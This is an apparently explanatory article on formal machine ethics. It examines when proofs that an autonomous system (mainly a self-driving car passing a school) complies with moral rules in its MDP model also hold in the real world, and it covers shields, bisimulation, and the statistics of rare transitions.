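# Ethical compliance defined on an agent's internal model versus on the real world

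## How ethical compliance is defined and proved

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and care robots, act within moral rules. In some of its methods, the designers state a rule, a computer works out how the system should behave, and the designers prove mathematically that this behaviour never breaks the rule. The proof applies to a model, which is a simplified description of the system and its surroundings. It consists of the situations that can arise, the odds of passing from one to another, and labels for those that count as morally bad. Whether the system also follows the rule on a real street or hospital ward depends on how well the model fits that place.

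Suppose the designers of a self-driving car have proved that it never drives at normal speed among heavy pedestrian traffic. The car turns onto a street, its sensors register light traffic, and it accelerates to the speed limit. Halfway along, a school lets out and the street fills with children, but the car doesn't slow down. In the designers' model, the car observes a street's traffic level once, on entering, and that level stays the same until the next junction. The proof is correct for this model, but the car breaks the rule on the real street because the model leaves out traffic that becomes heavy after the car enters.

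### Models, policies and shields

The standard model in this work is the Markov decision process (MDP). A *state* is everything the model represents about the system's situation. For the car, this is the junction or road it is on, the type of road, whether pedestrian traffic there is light or heavy, and whether its own speed is low, normal or high. An *action* is something the system can do in a state, such as turn onto a road or accelerate to a certain speed. The *transition model* T gives the probability T(s, a, s′) of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. A *reward* scores each step, and the car scores better the less time it spends. A starting distribution d gives the probability of beginning in each state. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include any part of the past that matters.

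A *policy*, written π, assigns an action π(s) to every state s. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less.

*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) represents each state as a combination of *state factors*, with one value for each factor. If traffic level is the only factor that concerns pedestrians, then a road with thirty commuters on it and the same road with thirty toddlers on it are the same state, so the policy treats them alike. A *moral label* records a morally relevant fact about a state, such as "forbidden" or "duty neglected". Because labels are attached to states, two situations with the same factor values get the same labels, even if they differ morally.

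Instead of choosing the whole policy in advance, engineers can impose a rule with a *shield*, a component that sits between the system and its surroundings and blocks any action that could break a stated constraint. The shield checks the current state and the system's chosen action, lets the action through if it is on a list of allowed actions, and otherwise substitutes one that is. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how engineers compute that list. They first mark the unsafe states, such as those where a delivery drone has hit a building. An algorithm then works backwards, marking every state from which the wind could force the drone into a marked state whatever the drone does, until there are no more states to mark. From any unmarked state, the drone can always avoid the unsafe states, and the shield allows only actions that keep it in unmarked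 states. Where such absolute safety cannot be guaranteed, engineers use a threshold instead, and the shield allows an action if the drone can afterwards keep the probability of a crash within the next h steps at or below some small number ε.

All of this happens inside the model. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield as enforcing that decisions are safe "within the assumed model". A shield can keep the drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the vision system recognises a crane as an obstacle. According to the overview, it also gives no protection against a bad state that the model lists as harmless.

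### The 2021 definition

The definition that later work on ethical MDPs cites and extends comes from Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*. An ethically compliant autonomous system, in their terms, is a triple ⟨D, E, ρ⟩. The decision-making model D, for which they use an MDP, contains what the system needs for its task and nothing moral. The ethical context E contains the moral information, for instance a list of forbidden states. The moral principle ρ is a function that takes a policy and returns "moral" or "immoral". The system's objective is then to

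maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to ρ(π),

where V(π) is the policy's expected total reward. Of all the policies that satisfy the principle, the planner takes the one that does the task best.

A system is *realizable* if at least one policy satisfies the principle. If none does, the authors advise the developer to reconsider the system's moral implications, and perhaps to add to the model or adjust the ethical context where that seems safe. Realizability is also a property of the model. Suppose a system is unrealizable because every available policy carries a tiny risk of a forbidden state. Rounding those probabilities down to zero in the model would make the system realizable without changing the actual risk on the road.

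In the 2021 method, ρ represents whether a policy π of a decision-making model D is moral within an ethical context E. The short form ρ(π) omits D and E, so a fuller notation would be ρ(π; D, E). *Compliance in the model* means that this expression is true, so the policy satisfies the principle when evaluated with the agent's own states, probabilities and labels. *Compliance in the world* means that the policy satisfies the same principle when evaluated with the true states, the true probabilities and the actual moral facts. The 2021 method proves compliance in the model.

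Svegliato and colleagues give two reasons for not building morality into the reward function as penalties for bad states. Small changes to a reward function can produce large and unforeseen changes in behaviour, and using a single number for both task and ethics means deciding how much harm a saved minute is worth. Nashed and colleagues add that systems that mix the two kinds of reward cannot produce guarantees.

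The planner guarantees compliance by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums. The unknowns are *occupancy measures* μ(s, a), which count how many times, on average and with later times counting for less, the policy takes action a in state s. A set of equations requires visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states, which are calculated using T. The moral principle is added to the program as a further constraint on μ, so any policy the solver returns satisfies it. The method does not include a step that compares T with the real world.

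### The principles in full

The simplest principle is a ban. Svegliato and colleagues present it as an approximation of divine command theory, the view that an act is right or wrong according to what a divine being commands or forbids, but it would serve for any absolute prohibition. The ethical context is a set F of forbidden states. A policy π satisfies the principle when

T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s in S and every forbidden state f in F.

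For the car, the forbidden states F are of two kinds. In *hazardous* states, the car is on any road at high speed. In *inconsiderate* states, it is on a road at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. When the car is on a road with heavy pedestrian traffic, the action "accelerate to normal speed" leads to an inconsiderate state, so any policy that chooses that action there fails the check. The action "accelerate to low speed" leads to a permitted state. Checking every combination of state, action and forbidden state takes at most 2|S||A||F| computations, which a computer can do quickly for a small city.

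Every symbol in the formula refers to the agent's model. The states s come from the agent's list, so the formula doesn't check situations missing from that list. The probability T, which must be exactly zero, comes from the agent's transition model. Designers often write a zero because an event is rare or because leaving it out keeps the model small. In the school example, the zero stands for the assumption that traffic does not change between junctions. The set F contains the states that someone has chosen to label as forbidden. The example on the npm page for *morality*, the authors' software library, builds an agent on a grid of three rows and five columns and creates its ethics from a list of state numbers, [0, 4, 10], so state 4 is forbidden because a developer put it in the list.

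The constraint that the solver uses is also slightly weaker than the principle, which covers every state. The constraint requires T(s, a, f) · μ(s, a) = 0, and μ is zero for any state that the policy never visits in the model, so the constraint allows every action there. If the car enters a state that its model counts as unreachable, the constraint places no moral restriction on what it does next.

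The second principle replaces the ban with a budget. It approximates the theory of prima facie duties, which goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross and on which an agent has several basic duties that can pull against each other. The ethical context has a set of duties Δ, a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s, and a tolerance τ. A policy satisfies the principle when its expected cumulative penalty, averaged over starting states, stays within the tolerance:

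Σ d(s) · J(s) ≤ τ, summing over all states s.

The expected cumulative penalty J from a state s is

J(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · [ p(s′) + J(s′) ], summing over all next states s′,

where p(s′) is the total of the penalties φ(δ, s′) for the duties that the agent neglects in s′. So the agent pays for what it neglects on arrival, and then for everything it can expect to neglect from there on.

The car has two duties. It neglects *smooth operation* when it drives at low speed in light traffic, which carries a low penalty. It neglects *careful operation* when it drives at high speed, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, which carries a high penalty. In the paper's city, each road has heavy traffic with probability 0.2. If the high penalty is 5 and the car crosses three roads at normal speed whatever the traffic, the expected penalty, ignoring discounting, is 3 × 0.2 × 5 = 3. With a tolerance of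 3, one of the settings used in the paper, the policy just passes. If the probability were 0.3, the expected penalty would be 4.5 and the same policy would be immoral. The exact values of T matter here because they weight every penalty in the sum. The labels specify which duties are neglected in each state and the size of each penalty.

The principle as printed adds up penalties at full weight, but the linear program's constraint uses discounted occupancy measures, which give later penalties less weight. The constraint therefore bounds a smaller total. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty ten steps into a trip counts for about 35 percent of its full weight. On long trips, a policy could satisfy the constraint and still exceed the tolerance in the printed formula, even if the model were perfect.

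A budget also differs from a ban in that compliance depends partly on what the system would have done in states that never came up. A proof by Heck and colleagues about shields illustrates this. A chance event sends a system to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and one that is certain to end badly, and the rule allows a bad ending with probability at most 0.5. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the states complies, whichever state it is, but a policy that takes it in both always ends badly. A shield has information only about the branch the system is on, so it must either allow the policy that breaks the rule or interfere with one that complies. Checking compliance with a budget therefore requires a model, because a record of one run doesn't show what the system would have done in the other state.

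The third principle, based on virtue ethics, is imitation. A policy satisfies it when the action in each state is one that a moral exemplar took in that state, according to a stored set of *moral trajectories*. The formula does not include T, but what counts as the same state depends heavily on the state list, and the exemplar may have been responding to something that the agent's factors leave out.

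| Principle | What the state list S supplies | What the transition model T supplies | What the moral labels supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | The situations to check | The probability of entering a forbidden state, which must be 0 | The set F |
| Duties with penalties | The situations that can incur a penalty | The weight on every penalty | Neglected duties, penalties φ, tolerance τ |
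| Moral exemplars | The test for "the same situation" | Nothing in the formula | The trajectories to copy |

### What the experiments measured

Svegliato and colleagues tested all three principles on three trips through a simulated city. Speed limits were 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour, and pedestrian traffic on a road was light with probability 0.8. They measured the *price of morality*, the largest gap in value, over all states, between the best policy with the moral principle and the best policy without it, and reported it as a percentage of the latter's value. When only hazardous states were forbidden, the price was between 14.55 and 20.12 percent, depending on the trip. Forbidding inconsiderate states as well raised it to between 21.13 and 27.92 percent. For duties, the price fell as the tolerance rose, to between 7.15 and 18.87 percent at the loosest setting. Cautious exemplars produced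 the same price as the longer forbidden list on all three trips, to two decimal places. This is as expected, because both leave the car at normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. With exemplars who also avoided highways and crowded places such as the school, the price was 94.43 percent on one trip.

In a user study, seven planning and robotics experts, who knew MDPs but not ethics, wrote the same moral requirements for a car in two ways. The car could drive at high speed in light traffic or normal speed in heavy traffic at most once per trip on average, and never at high speed in heavy traffic. When the experts defined duties and penalties, every resulting policy was optimal and met the requirements, and development took 24 minutes on average. When they edited the reward function, most policies either were too slow or broke the requirements, and development took 45 minutes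 on average. The sample is small, but the difference is in the expected direction and is useful evidence about which method leads to fewer design errors.

The experts received a ready-made decision-making model and planned with it. The authors then counted violations over ten simulations per policy. They describe no separate simulator with different probabilities and no road test for either experiment, so the violations appear to come from the same transition model and labels that the planner used. This count can reveal a developer's mistake in writing down the requirements, but it could not have revealed a mistake in the traffic probabilities, because the simulation would have contained the same mistake.

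The paper's ethics statement stresses that defining an ethically compliant system does not guarantee perfect compliance in the real world, and that the system's quality is limited by "the accuracy of its decision-making model, ethical framework, and ethical context". It also proposes ethical documentation for owners, which could disclose, for example, that a car takes account of pedestrians but not of wildlife. The statement does not separate two sources of error. The model can misrepresent the streets, and the ethical context can misrepresent what the developers or the people affected value. Better traffic data would help only with the first.

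### Proofs about beliefs

Another line of work builds agents out of explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and deliberately limits its proofs to what the agent believes and decides. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, start from the usual safety property □¬bad, which means that at every future moment nothing bad is the case. They replace it with □B¬bad, which means that at every future moment the agent *believes* that nothing bad is the case. (They gloss this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is slightly weaker, since an agent with no opinion would satisfy the gloss but not the formula.) A program called a model checker then runs the agent's code through every possible combination of incoming perceptions. The checker needs no detailed model of the surroundings, and it cannot tell a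 true perception from a false one. They write that the guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". Their reason is that nobody can exhaustively verify a system together with its environment, and that attempts to do so hide assumptions about the world inside a model, where users and even the modellers may not notice them.

This result is closer to the MDP proofs than it looks. Those proofs show that the agent never reaches a forbidden state, but only within its transition model, which is a kind of belief about what actions do. They add useful arithmetic over those beliefs but don't test them against the real world.

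One task that has been run both in a model and on physical robots illustrates the gap between the model and the real world. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a *consequence engine*, a component that simulates each available action, scores the outcomes and passes on the ethically best actions. In the scenario, two humans walk towards a hole, and a robot can divert them by getting in their way. Winfield and colleagues had earlier built this with small robots, two of which stood in for the humans. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt it on a five-by-five grid because the model checker needs a finite number of states. They proved that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

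They also computed probabilities for the grid, where the first human never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875. The robot therefore saves at least one human every time and both in about 28 percent of runs. The physical robot saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent. The two programs were not identical, and the stand-in humans moved differently, but the authors attribute the gap mainly to the crude grid environment, in which the robot can reach any square in a single step. The proof about beliefs holds throughout and would still hold if the robot's simulator were worse. They note that such a system cannot perform better than its simulator allows.

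An agent's moral information can also be wrong even when it has all the physical facts. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, describe a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants from a fire. The house followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Its designers had given "lights on" a value of −1, because of the electricity used, and "people are safe" a value of 10. In the dark, people needed the lights on to see their way out, so the house counted the lights as a bad means to a good end and judged the rescue impermissible. The reasoning component worked as written. Dennis and Fisher conclude that verifiers must check that the implementation follows the ethical theory and also test on concrete scenarios whether the rules are the right ones. A correct implementation gives no assurance that the rules are right.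 They doubt that sign-off by stakeholders would have caught this error, because the −1 looks harmless.

### Later formalisms and three standards of wrongdoing

Newer definitions represent ethics in more detail but depend just as much on a given model. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, mark individual transitions as promoting or demoting moral values such as prudence and honesty, and look first for policies that do the least harm. They assign moral worth only to transitions with a probability above zero, so an event that is impossible in the model has none. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, evaluate one MDP under several moral theories and compare policies by hypothetical retrospection, an imagined look back from each outcome. Their planner returns the least objectionable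 policy even where a 2021 system would be unrealizable. In their main example, a diabetic must decide whether to steal a neighbour's insulin. The problem statement gives the probability that he dies during each hour of waiting as 0.6, just as the other definitions take the transition function T as given.

None of these definitions settles whether the car outside the school has done wrong, or has merely had a bad model. The British philosopher Derek Parfit separated several senses of "wrong", which The Philosophers' Magazine discusses in *not knowing everything that matters*. Three of them matter here:

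- *Fact-relative*: the act would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts.
- *Evidence-relative*: the act would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent believed what the available evidence supports, and those beliefs were true.
- *Belief-relative*: the act would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's beliefs about the facts were true.

If we judge the car by the facts, it does wrong as soon as the children are on the street. If we judge it by its beliefs, it does no wrong, provided the traffic level stored in its state counts as a belief. If we judge it by the evidence, the answer depends on details the story doesn't give, such as whether the cameras were already picking up the children while the stored value was still "light".

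## When compliance in the model carries over to the world

A proof that an agent complies in its model also holds in the real world if every real situation has a counterpart in the model with the same moral label and the same probabilities for what happens next. The agent must also know which counterpart it is in and carry out its actions as planned.

### The school road

A car drives along a single road past a school. Its model has eight states. The car starts at the *near junction* and turns onto the road, where pedestrian traffic is *light* with probability 0.8 and *heavy* with probability 0.2. Svegliato and colleagues use these figures for their city. The car then accelerates to low or normal speed, reaching *light-low*, *light-normal*, *heavy-low* or *heavy-normal*, and cruises to the *far junction*. An action that makes no sense in a state, such as cruising at a junction, leaves the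 state unchanged. The only forbidden state is *heavy-normal*. The policy is to drive at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic.

This policy complies in the model. The car can enter heavy-normal only by accelerating to normal speed in the state heavy, where the policy chooses low speed. Even if the car started in heavy-normal, the policy would make it cruise on to the far junction. So T(s, π(s), heavy-normal) = 0 for all eight states. The car passes the school at normal speed on 80 percent of trips and at low speed on the rest. A policy that always chose normal speed would not comply, because it would enter the forbidden state with probability 0.2.

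The real road has far more than eight states. A *world state* w specifies everything that could matter, including how many people are on the road, how old they are, how fast the car is going and how worn its brakes are. Let P(w, a, w′) be the true probability of moving from w to w′ after action a, and let F* be the set of truly forbidden world states.

### The map h and the four conditions

A map h assigns to each world state w the model state h(w) that represents it. If "heavy" means twenty or more pedestrians, h maps a road with a car cruising at 15 miles per hour to heavy-low whether there are 25 pedestrians or 60. The world states that h maps to the same model state form that model state's *class*. The map is a device for comparing the model with the world. The car does not compute h, and its sensors may put it in a model state other than h(w).

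Compliance in the model carries over to the world under four conditions:

1. *Matching transitions.* For every world state w, action a and model state s′, the true probability of landing somewhere in the class of s′ equals the model's probability: Σ P(w, a, w′) = T(h(w), a, s′), summing over all w′ with h(w′) = s′.
2. *Matching labels.* A world state w is in F* exactly when h(w) is in F.
3. *Known state.* Whenever the world is in state w, the agent takes itself to be in h(w).
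4. *Faithful execution.* The action that the policy chooses is the action that happens.

For anything that depends on whole trips, the true chance of starting in each class must also equal the model's starting distribution d.

The model's transition probabilities must match the world's in every world state, not just on average. Suppose a quarter of trips begin as school opens, when the probability of heavy traffic is 0.5, and the probability for all other trips is 0.1. The average is 0.2, as in the model, but no trip has a 0.2 probability of heavy traffic. Adding the time of day to the model's state would fix this.

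The four conditions also compare the model with the world only when the model takes a step. If the car speeds up and slows down again between two steps, it can break the rule even though all four conditions hold.

### Why the conditions are enough

For a ban, the argument takes one step. Suppose the car is in world state w. It knows that its model state is h(w), and it executes the action π(h(w)). Because transitions match, the true probability of landing in the class of a forbidden state f is T(h(w), π(h(w)), f), which was proved to be zero in the model. Because labels match, every truly forbidden world state lies in the class of some forbidden model state, so the car has no chance of entering one.

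A budget applies to the total penalty over a whole trip, so the proof uses induction on the number of steps. It must show that any sequence of model states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ has the same probability in the model as the corresponding sequence of classes has in the world.

- With no steps taken, the claim holds because the starting probabilities match.
- Suppose it holds for n steps. In the world, the car is now in some world state in the class of sₙ. Whichever one it is, the agent takes itself to be in sₙ and executes π(sₙ), and the probability of landing in the class of sₙ₊₁ is T(sₙ, π(sₙ), sₙ₊₁). The model multiplies by the same number, so the claim holds for n + 1 steps.

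The second step works because the probability is the same for every world state in the class, so how the car got there doesn't matter. On the school road, the sequence near junction, heavy, heavy-low, far junction has probability 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2 in both the model and the world. Expected penalties are then also equal, as long as the labels that must match include the duties neglected in each state and the size of each penalty.

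### Bisimulation and state abstraction

Computer scientists have long studied when a small model can stand in for a large one. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) gives the standard definition of a *bisimulation*, a grouping of states in which any two states in the same group have the same label and the same probability of moving into each group. This definition applies to Markov chains, and an MDP with a fixed policy is a Markov chain, so transitions have to match only for the actions that the policy takes. If the car never accelerates to normal speed in heavy traffic, it does no harm for the model to be wrong about what would happen if it did.

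In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997), Dean and Givan used the idea to shrink MDPs before solving them. Their algorithm starts from a rough division of the states into blocks and looks for a block whose members differ in their probability of reaching some block under some action. It splits that block and repeats until no such block remains. They proved that this gives the coarsest division that works, and that an optimal policy for the reduced model gives an optimal policy for the original.

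Dean and Givan start by separating states with different rewards, but one can instead start by separating states with different moral labels. On the school road, the starting blocks are the forbidden state, heavy-normal, and everything else. The state heavy splits off first, because accelerating to normal speed there leads to heavy-normal. The near junction splits off next, because turning there leads to heavy with probability 0.2. No action leads from the remaining five states to another block, so they stay together. The resulting four-block model is exact for this ban, but it can't be used to check the duty of smooth operation, which the car neglects at low speed in light traffic, because light-low and light-normal share a block.

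The match also preserves many requirements other than bans and budgets. According to *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023), bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the probability of a collision within ten steps is at most 0.01". However, that paper's definition allows one state to match another's move with a differently named action, which would be a problem for a policy that picks actions by name. An *MDP homomorphism* solves this by mapping state-action pairs, so that "low speed" can correspond to one throttle command in a car and another in a van. If every action keeps its name, an MDP homomorphism reduces to ordinary bisimulation, according to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026).

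Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove the closest published result to the one above in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their map may merge two states only if these have the same labels, the same available actions and the same possible transition probabilities into each class. They prove that a shield built on the merged model keeps the probability of breaking a safety rule within a chosen limit in the full system, even if that system has infinitely many states. They do not list known state and faithful execution as conditions because their set-up already assumes that the shield reads the correct merged state and that the chosen action takes place. Anyone who applies the theorem to a physical car has to establish both separately.

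An agent whose model matches the world well may still not know which state it is in. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) compare bisimulation with trace equivalence, which treats two states as the same if they produce the same observations with the same probabilities. They show that the relationship between the two depends on how much, and what kind of, information about the state the agent can observe.

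An exact match is sufficient but not always necessary. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) defines a looser standard for abstract models in planning and proves that some pairs of models meet it although no homomorphism or bisimulation connects them. For discounted totals, Zhang (2026) proves in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* that an exact match preserves a policy's value and that a near match changes it by a bounded amount that depends on the mismatch in rewards and transition probabilities. A slightly inaccurate model therefore gives a slightly inaccurate expected penalty. A ban has no such margin, because raising the probability of the forbidden outcome from 0 to even 0.001 makes a policy noncompliant.

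### Weaker conditions for an absolute prohibition

In another respect, a ban is easier to carry over. It depends only on which transitions are possible, so the model may get every probability wrong as long as it has no false zeros. Two one-sided conditions can then replace matching transitions and matching labels:

- *No missing transitions.* If P(w, a, w′) > 0, then T(h(w), a, h(w′)) > 0.
- *No missing prohibitions.* If w is in F*, then h(w) is in F.

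The assumptions of known state and faithful execution are unchanged. To see that this is enough, suppose the car in world state w takes the action π(h(w)) and could enter a truly forbidden state w′. Then h(w′) is in F, and T(h(w), π(h(w)), h(w′)) is greater than zero. But under a policy that complies in the model, this probability is zero, so the car cannot enter w′. If heavy traffic on the school road really has probability 0.6, the car drives slowly more often than the designers expected but still obeys the ban.

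A budget needs more than a model with no missing transitions. Suppose such a model gives heavy traffic a probability of 0.1 when the true probability is 0.2. For a policy of driving at normal speed on every trip, the calculated penalty is then half the real one.

Shields for absolute rules depend on these one-sided conditions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield from a rough description of the environment, which must allow every sequence of events that the real environment can produce. In one example, a 100-litre hot-water tank must never overflow. The description gives ranges for the flow rates, without probabilities. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening it when the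 tank holds more than 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank.

They find the shield by solving a game in which the system plays against its environment. The algorithm counts the game as a win for the system if the environment does something the description excludes because, they explain, the system "only needs to work correctly in environments that conform to the abstraction". Their correctness proof therefore shows that the tank can break the rule only after behaving in a way the description excludes. If the inflow pipe could deliver 4 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could flood the room without contradicting the theorem.

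### The price of caution

Designers can satisfy the one-sided conditions by adding a transition or a prohibition whenever they are in doubt, but each addition can rule out harmless policies. Suppose the school road's designers worry that traffic may become heavy while the car is cruising, so they add a small probability of moving from light-normal to heavy-normal. The car can now drive down the road without that risk only at low speed, even when the road is nearly empty. If the designers then forbid heavy-low too, because a slow car can also hurt a child, a compliant car can only stand still on the one trip in five that meets heavy traffic. If they also forbid that, because a stationary car blocks the street, no policy complies and the system is unrealizable.

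Even without extra prohibitions, a coarse model can have this effect. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) divide a continuous space into a grid of cells, which serve as the model's states. They count a move from one cell to another as possible if any point in the first cell can make it, and a cell as safe only if every point in it is safe. They prove that a strategy that is safe on the grid is safe in the original space, and show that the converse fails. In their example, a point circles an obstacle without touching it. But on a four-by-four grid, the cells that overlap the obstacle are unsafe, and a neighbouring cell becomes unsafe too because some point in it moves into one of them. Repeating this step marks all sixteen cells unsafe, so no permitted strategy is left.

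More cells would help, but Brorholt and colleagues get a better result by changing what the cells represent. When they describe the point by its angle and its distance from the centre, the distance never changes, and the unsafe region does not spread. For a bouncing ball, they replaced a grid of 520,000 cells based on position and velocity with one of 650 cells based on energy and velocity, which cut the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. The designers of the school road could similarly add a state factor for whether the school bell is about to ring. They would then need to allow for sudden crowds only at those times, and the car could drive at normal speed for the rest of the day.

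Uncertainty about probabilities has the same drawback. In one test by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, a version of Pacman with slippery movement, the sets of probabilities learned from too few samples were so wide that no shield could meet the required safety level.

### How each condition can fail

In each case below, the policy still passes the check in the original eight-state model or, in the last row, in a retrained one.

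| What happens on the school road | Condition that fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| School lets out while the car is cruising at normal speed | Matching transitions | The car is at normal speed in heavy traffic |
| Heavy traffic has probability 0.3, and the model has 0.2 | Matching transitions | The ban still holds, but a budget calculated with 0.2 may not |
| Twelve toddlers are on the road, too few to count as heavy traffic | Matching labels | The car passes them at normal speed, which is truly forbidden |
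| Low sun blinds the camera, and the car registers a crowd as light traffic | Known state | The car chooses normal speed in heavy traffic |
| The policy chooses low speed, but a faulty throttle takes the car to 25 miles per hour | Faithful execution | The car is at normal speed in heavy traffic |
| The car learns a new model in which "light" includes some crowded streets | Matching labels, and possibly matching transitions | The car drives at normal speed through those crowds |

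The toddlers and the twelve adults share the state light-normal, but the car may pass only the adults at normal speed, so no single label for that state is right for both groups. The designers can forbid the state, which also keeps the car from passing the adults at normal speed, or they can add a state factor that distinguishes toddlers from adults.

Mathematically, an engineer could also treat the throttle fault as a mismatch in transitions, by giving the model a small probability that "accelerate to low speed" ends at normal speed. Keeping faithful execution separate is still useful in practice because collecting better traffic counts would not fix the throttle.

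### Failing in the model and complying in the world

A policy can also fail the check on the model but comply in the world. Suppose the designers' model allows traffic to become heavy while the car is cruising, but the real school keeps its gates shut whenever a car is on the road. Driving at normal speed in light traffic then fails the check, although it never breaks the rule on the real road. With a budget, a wrong probability can cause the same error. If heavy traffic has probability 0.2 in the world but 0.3 in the model, driving at normal speed on three roads stays within the tolerance of 3 in the world but exceeds it in the model.

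A policy can fail in this way even when all four conditions hold, because the ban applies to every state on the agent's list, including states that correspond to nothing in the world. Suppose the list includes heavy pedestrian traffic on a fenced motorway, a state the agent has probability zero of reaching. A policy that would accelerate to normal speed in that state fails the check, although no car could ever be in it. Excluding such cases requires every model state to represent at least one world state, a condition Hamel-De le Court and colleagues impose on their map.

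Finally, two failures can cancel out. Suppose the camera registers heavy traffic as light, so the policy chooses normal speed, but an engine fault holds the car at 15 miles per hour. The conditions of known state and faithful execution have both failed, but the car still passes the school at the speed the rule requires. A failed condition removes the guarantee, but whether the car then breaks the rule depends on the policy and on what else has failed.

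## When the model's transition probabilities are wrong

If a car's model has the right states and labels but the wrong transition probabilities, a policy that obeys a ban in the model can still break it on the road. This can happen if the model assigns zero probability to even one transition that is actually possible. A policy that must keep its expected penalty below a set tolerance can still do so despite small errors, provided its expected penalty in the model is far enough below that tolerance. Designers can calculate the margin needed.

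### One missing transition

On the school road, the car drives at normal speed when traffic is light, and its model gives probability zero to traffic becoming heavy before the far junction. Suppose the true probability is 0.01. Traffic is light on 80 percent of trips, so the car enters the forbidden state heavy-normal on 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.8 percent of trips. The probability of 200 trips without a violation is 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 0.20, so the probability that the car drives at normal speed through a crowd at least once in 200 trips is about 0.80. In a fleet that makes 2,000 such trips a day, this would happen about 16 times daily.

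A budget is much less sensitive to this mistake. With a penalty of 5 for heavy-normal, the missing transition adds 0.008 × 5 = 0.04 to the expected penalty of a trip down one such road, or 0.12 for three such roads. A policy with a calculated penalty of 2.5 would still be well within a tolerance of 3.

### Why counting cannot establish a zero

Even a careful designer can assign zero probability to an outcome that is possible. The simplest way to estimate a transition probability is to divide the number of times the outcome occurred by the number of trials, which gives zero for anything that never occurred. If the true probability of a sudden crowd in light traffic is 0.01 per pass, a designer who observes 100 passes has about a 37% chance of seeing no crowd (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and entering zero in the model.

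A longer survey makes this less likely but never rules it out. After N trials without the event, the 95 percent upper bound on its probability p is the value at which such a clean record would have had a probability of only 0.05:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this bound for patients in small trials. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Drug regulators call it the rule of three and, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, require it for side effects that no trial participant had. For the car, the upper bound on the probability of a sudden crowd is about 0.01 after 300 clean passes and about 0.001 after 3,000, and it stays above zero for every N. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are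 the Odds?*, point out that even a die that has shown the same face a million times in a row could be fair.

For rare and serious harms, even a useful upper bound takes an impractical amount of data. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND Corporation calculation that the vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. *Driving to Safety*, the RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concludes that existing fleets would need decades, and sometimes hundreds of years, to drive enough miles.

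A clean record is also only as reliable as the method of detection, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out for side effects. A car that reads the traffic level only once, when it enters a road, would never record a change halfway along, no matter how many times it drove that road.

Designers sometimes have better grounds for a zero probability than a count of observed cases. If a locked fence separates the school from the road, for example, they can justify the zero by inspecting the fence. Without such grounds, they can replace the ban with a limit that data can support, such as "at most 1 percent of trips". But this is a different moral principle, because an absolute ban does not permit the act on even one trip in a hundred.

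### An assumed minimum probability

The usual way to keep an exact zero is to assume that every possible transition in the real system has at least some minimum positive probability, p_min. Every possible transition then occurs often enough to show up in a reasonable amount of data.

*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) shows by example why some such assumption is necessary. A simulated system starts moving back and forth between two states, t and u, and an observer wants to know whether it can still reach a target state r. The overall probability of reaching r is 1 if there is an exit from u to r, because the system will eventually take it, and 0.5 if there isn't. The exit could be so improbable that no feasible amount of watching would reveal it. But if every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the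 probability of missing an exit k times in a row is at most 0.99ᵏ, which falls below 0.01 after about 500 visits to each state.

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use this assumption to give statistical guarantees for MDPs about which they know nothing else. With it, their algorithm often gives reasonably precise results within minutes, whereas earlier methods could need longer than the age of the universe even for MDPs with a handful of states.

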